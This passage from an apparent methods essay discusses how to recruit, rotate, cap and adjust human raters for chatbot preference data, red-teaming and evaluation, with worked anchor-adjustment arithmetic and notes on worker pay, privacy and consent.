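This calculation assumes that the 1-point difference between the two sets of new raters was caused by something that affected everyone, such as rising expectations of chatbots. If June's recruits just happened to be stricter, the effect of experience is 7 points. The estimate also applies only to raters who returned. If the raters who were becoming strictest found the work unbearable and quit, their March scores wouldn't show it.

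Choosing at random who leaves matters because a company that retires the raters who disagree most with the others turns rotation into another form of selection. Under the ITU's rules for testing small audio impairments, it is "never justifiable" to reject listeners for inconsistency with the average result, though listeners who can't identify the defects may be rejected.

The estimate is also fairly rough, because the 6-point effect has a standard error of about 1.4 points if raters vary as much as those in PRISM. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 newcomers, so hiring more people would reduce it much more than giving everybody more anchors.

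The right adjustment to June's scores depends on which standard the company wants:

| Purpose | Add to returning raters' scores | Add to newcomers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Match newcomers in June | 4 | 0 |
| Match the original pool in March | 5 | 1 |
| Remove only the effect of experience | 6 | 0 |

Suppose that in June the returning raters give a new chatbot an average of 64 and the newcomers give it 68. If everyone does the same amount of work, the raw average is 65.5. Adjusted to the March standard, both groups' averages are 69. The old chatbot's answers scored 60, so if the anchors are typical of those answers, the new chatbot has improved by 9 points, compared with only 5.5 in the raw figures.

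The agreement at 69 is a useful check on the correction from the anchors. If the adjusted averages had been 66 and 72, the correction would not have carried over to the new chatbot, perhaps because experienced raters were tired of its style in particular. In that case, the company should estimate the difference using anchors from the new chatbot. A fixed adjustment also fails near the ends of the scale, where a score of 98 can't rise by 5.

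Preference comparisons need a different scale, because points can't be added to a choice. Suppose returning raters pick the longer answer in 65% of anchor pairs and newcomers do so in 55%. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0.62 and 0.20, so experience and attrition together add 0.42. If returning raters are evenly split on a new pair, subtracting 0.42 gives an estimate that about 40% of newcomers would choose the longer answer. This corrects the expected share but doesn't identify which individual judgments to change. A developer could instead include the rater's experience as an input when training the reward model, then set it to zero when scoring answers. If experience also affects preferences about tone or caution, the anchors have to cover those as well.

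The error in the adjustment remains however many new items the raters judge. An analyst who bootstraps whole raters should therefore recalculate the adjustment from the anchors in each resample rather than treat it as a known constant.

### What rotation costs

Rotation loses skill that may have taken months to build. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, experts listed more possible consequences of harmful persuasion after practice than they had at first. If practice has a similar effect on people who check medical advice or computer code, replacing a third of them each month would let more mistakes through. ITU's point about small impairments also applies, since a newcomer can spot a blatant error but it may take experience to spot the errors in a very good answer.

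New raters also miss rulings that experienced raters have learned. Eckman and colleagues recommend letting instructions evolve as raters flag ambiguities. If some of the resulting rulings exist only in old chat messages, returning and new raters will apply different guidelines, and their differing judgments on the anchors will look like conditioning. Keeping a dated record of every ruling, which everyone reads before a round, reduces the problem.

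Workers bear much of the cost of capping and rotation. Eckman and colleagues report that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and have no job security. With a cap of 28 judgments at $1 each, a rater earns at most $28 before having to look for another job, and searching is usually unpaid. Tight caps may also tempt people to open second accounts, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. A developer can reduce the burden on workers by paying for training and qualification tests, stating in advance how long the work will last, and moving raters to unrelated projects when their turn ends. Moving raters to another chatbot project also maintains their income, but they bring their rating habits with them.

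Counting experience also requires a record of each person's past work. A list that links one identifier across several studies can reveal who judged sexual or violent material, who failed checks, and how someone answered politically sensitive questions. Combined with age, gender, race and education, it may identify a person. A developer can reduce this risk by having the vendor hold the list and report only an experience band, such as 0, 1–100 or more than 100 earlier judgments. Identifiers have to stay the same between rounds inside the company, but each published dataset can use new ones and include the experience band as a separate column.

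Consent is also a problem. Eckman and colleagues point out that raters are usually doing a task rather than being studied, but that research on their behaviour clearly involves human subjects, and that regulation lags behind practice. A company that randomly assigns workloads to measure conditioning is doing that kind of research. It should tell raters so, and nobody should lose work because their anchor scores changed.

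### Preference data

A developer collecting preference data should spread each round over many people, keep most of them for a few rounds, and limit each person's share of the total. The arithmetic behind spreading the work holds whenever ρ is above zero. The cap of about 30 judgments per person per round is less certain, because ρ and the costs in the example are assumptions. However, the optimum is flat enough that any cap from 15 to 55 would be reasonable at those costs.

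Replacing a third of the pool each round is a guess. No experiment has compared that rate with a quarter or a half, and the best rate depends on how quickly raters change, which nobody has measured for preference data. A developer can start at a third and replace fewer raters if returning and new raters differ little on the anchor items. About one item in 20 could be an anchor, though that number is also a guess.

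Specialists who check facts or code should stay longer, because skill matters more in that work and qualified replacements are scarce. The developer can still limit each specialist's share of the data and have a second specialist judge some of the same answers. When raters judge tone and style, replacing them loses less skill, and the developer has more reason to bring in new people.

### Red-teaming

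A cap on attacks per person would stop red-teamers just as they found a promising approach, so they should be free to continue. The developer can instead apply the cap when estimating the success rate, by randomly sampling up to 20 attacks (an arbitrary number) from each person, and still use every attack to list the ways the model fails. This keeps a few prolific attackers from dominating the rate.

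Each round should include skilled returning attackers and a substantial group of newcomers. The bug-bounty evidence supports recruiting newcomers, but only by analogy. An even split is a sensible starting point, though no experiment supports it. Paying attackers for their time instead of by the set should also encourage variety, but this is inferred from incentives and not from an experiment.

Eckman and colleagues describe the psychological harm from exposure to violence and abuse as well documented. That harm is reason enough to give raters breaks and a choice of other work, whatever the effect on the data. There is no comparable evidence for a particular length of break.

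### Evaluation

The final comparison of models needs the strictest separation, with raters who supplied none of the training data. The fall in accuracy on unseen labellers at OpenAI is direct evidence for this, though the effect was modest. If the claim concerns the general public, most of the raters should also have little experience of rating chatbots, though this is an extrapolation from the experiments with surveys and crowdworkers. If the claim is that doctors can rely on the answers, the raters should be experienced medical raters.

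Pandita and colleagues say three to five judgments per item is typical and recommend that creators of evaluation datasets consider collecting more. The extra judgments should come from additional raters where possible. To track improvement since the last release, the developer can have both returning and fresh raters judge the old and new models, as in the red-teaming design.

A developer can get the most from new raters by using them for evaluation first, while they are fresh, and then moving them to the training pool. It should never move raters from training to evaluation. Once a rater joins the training pool, their old evaluation judgments can no longer serve as test data for later reward models. This order is a matter of judgment, but it costs nothing extra if the developer was going to hire the person anyway.

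The reserve doesn't have to be large. At ρ = 0.05, 89 fresh raters making 28 judgments each could supply the equivalent of the roughly 1,050 independent judgments needed to detect a 55% win rate. This would cost about $6,000 at the prices used above.
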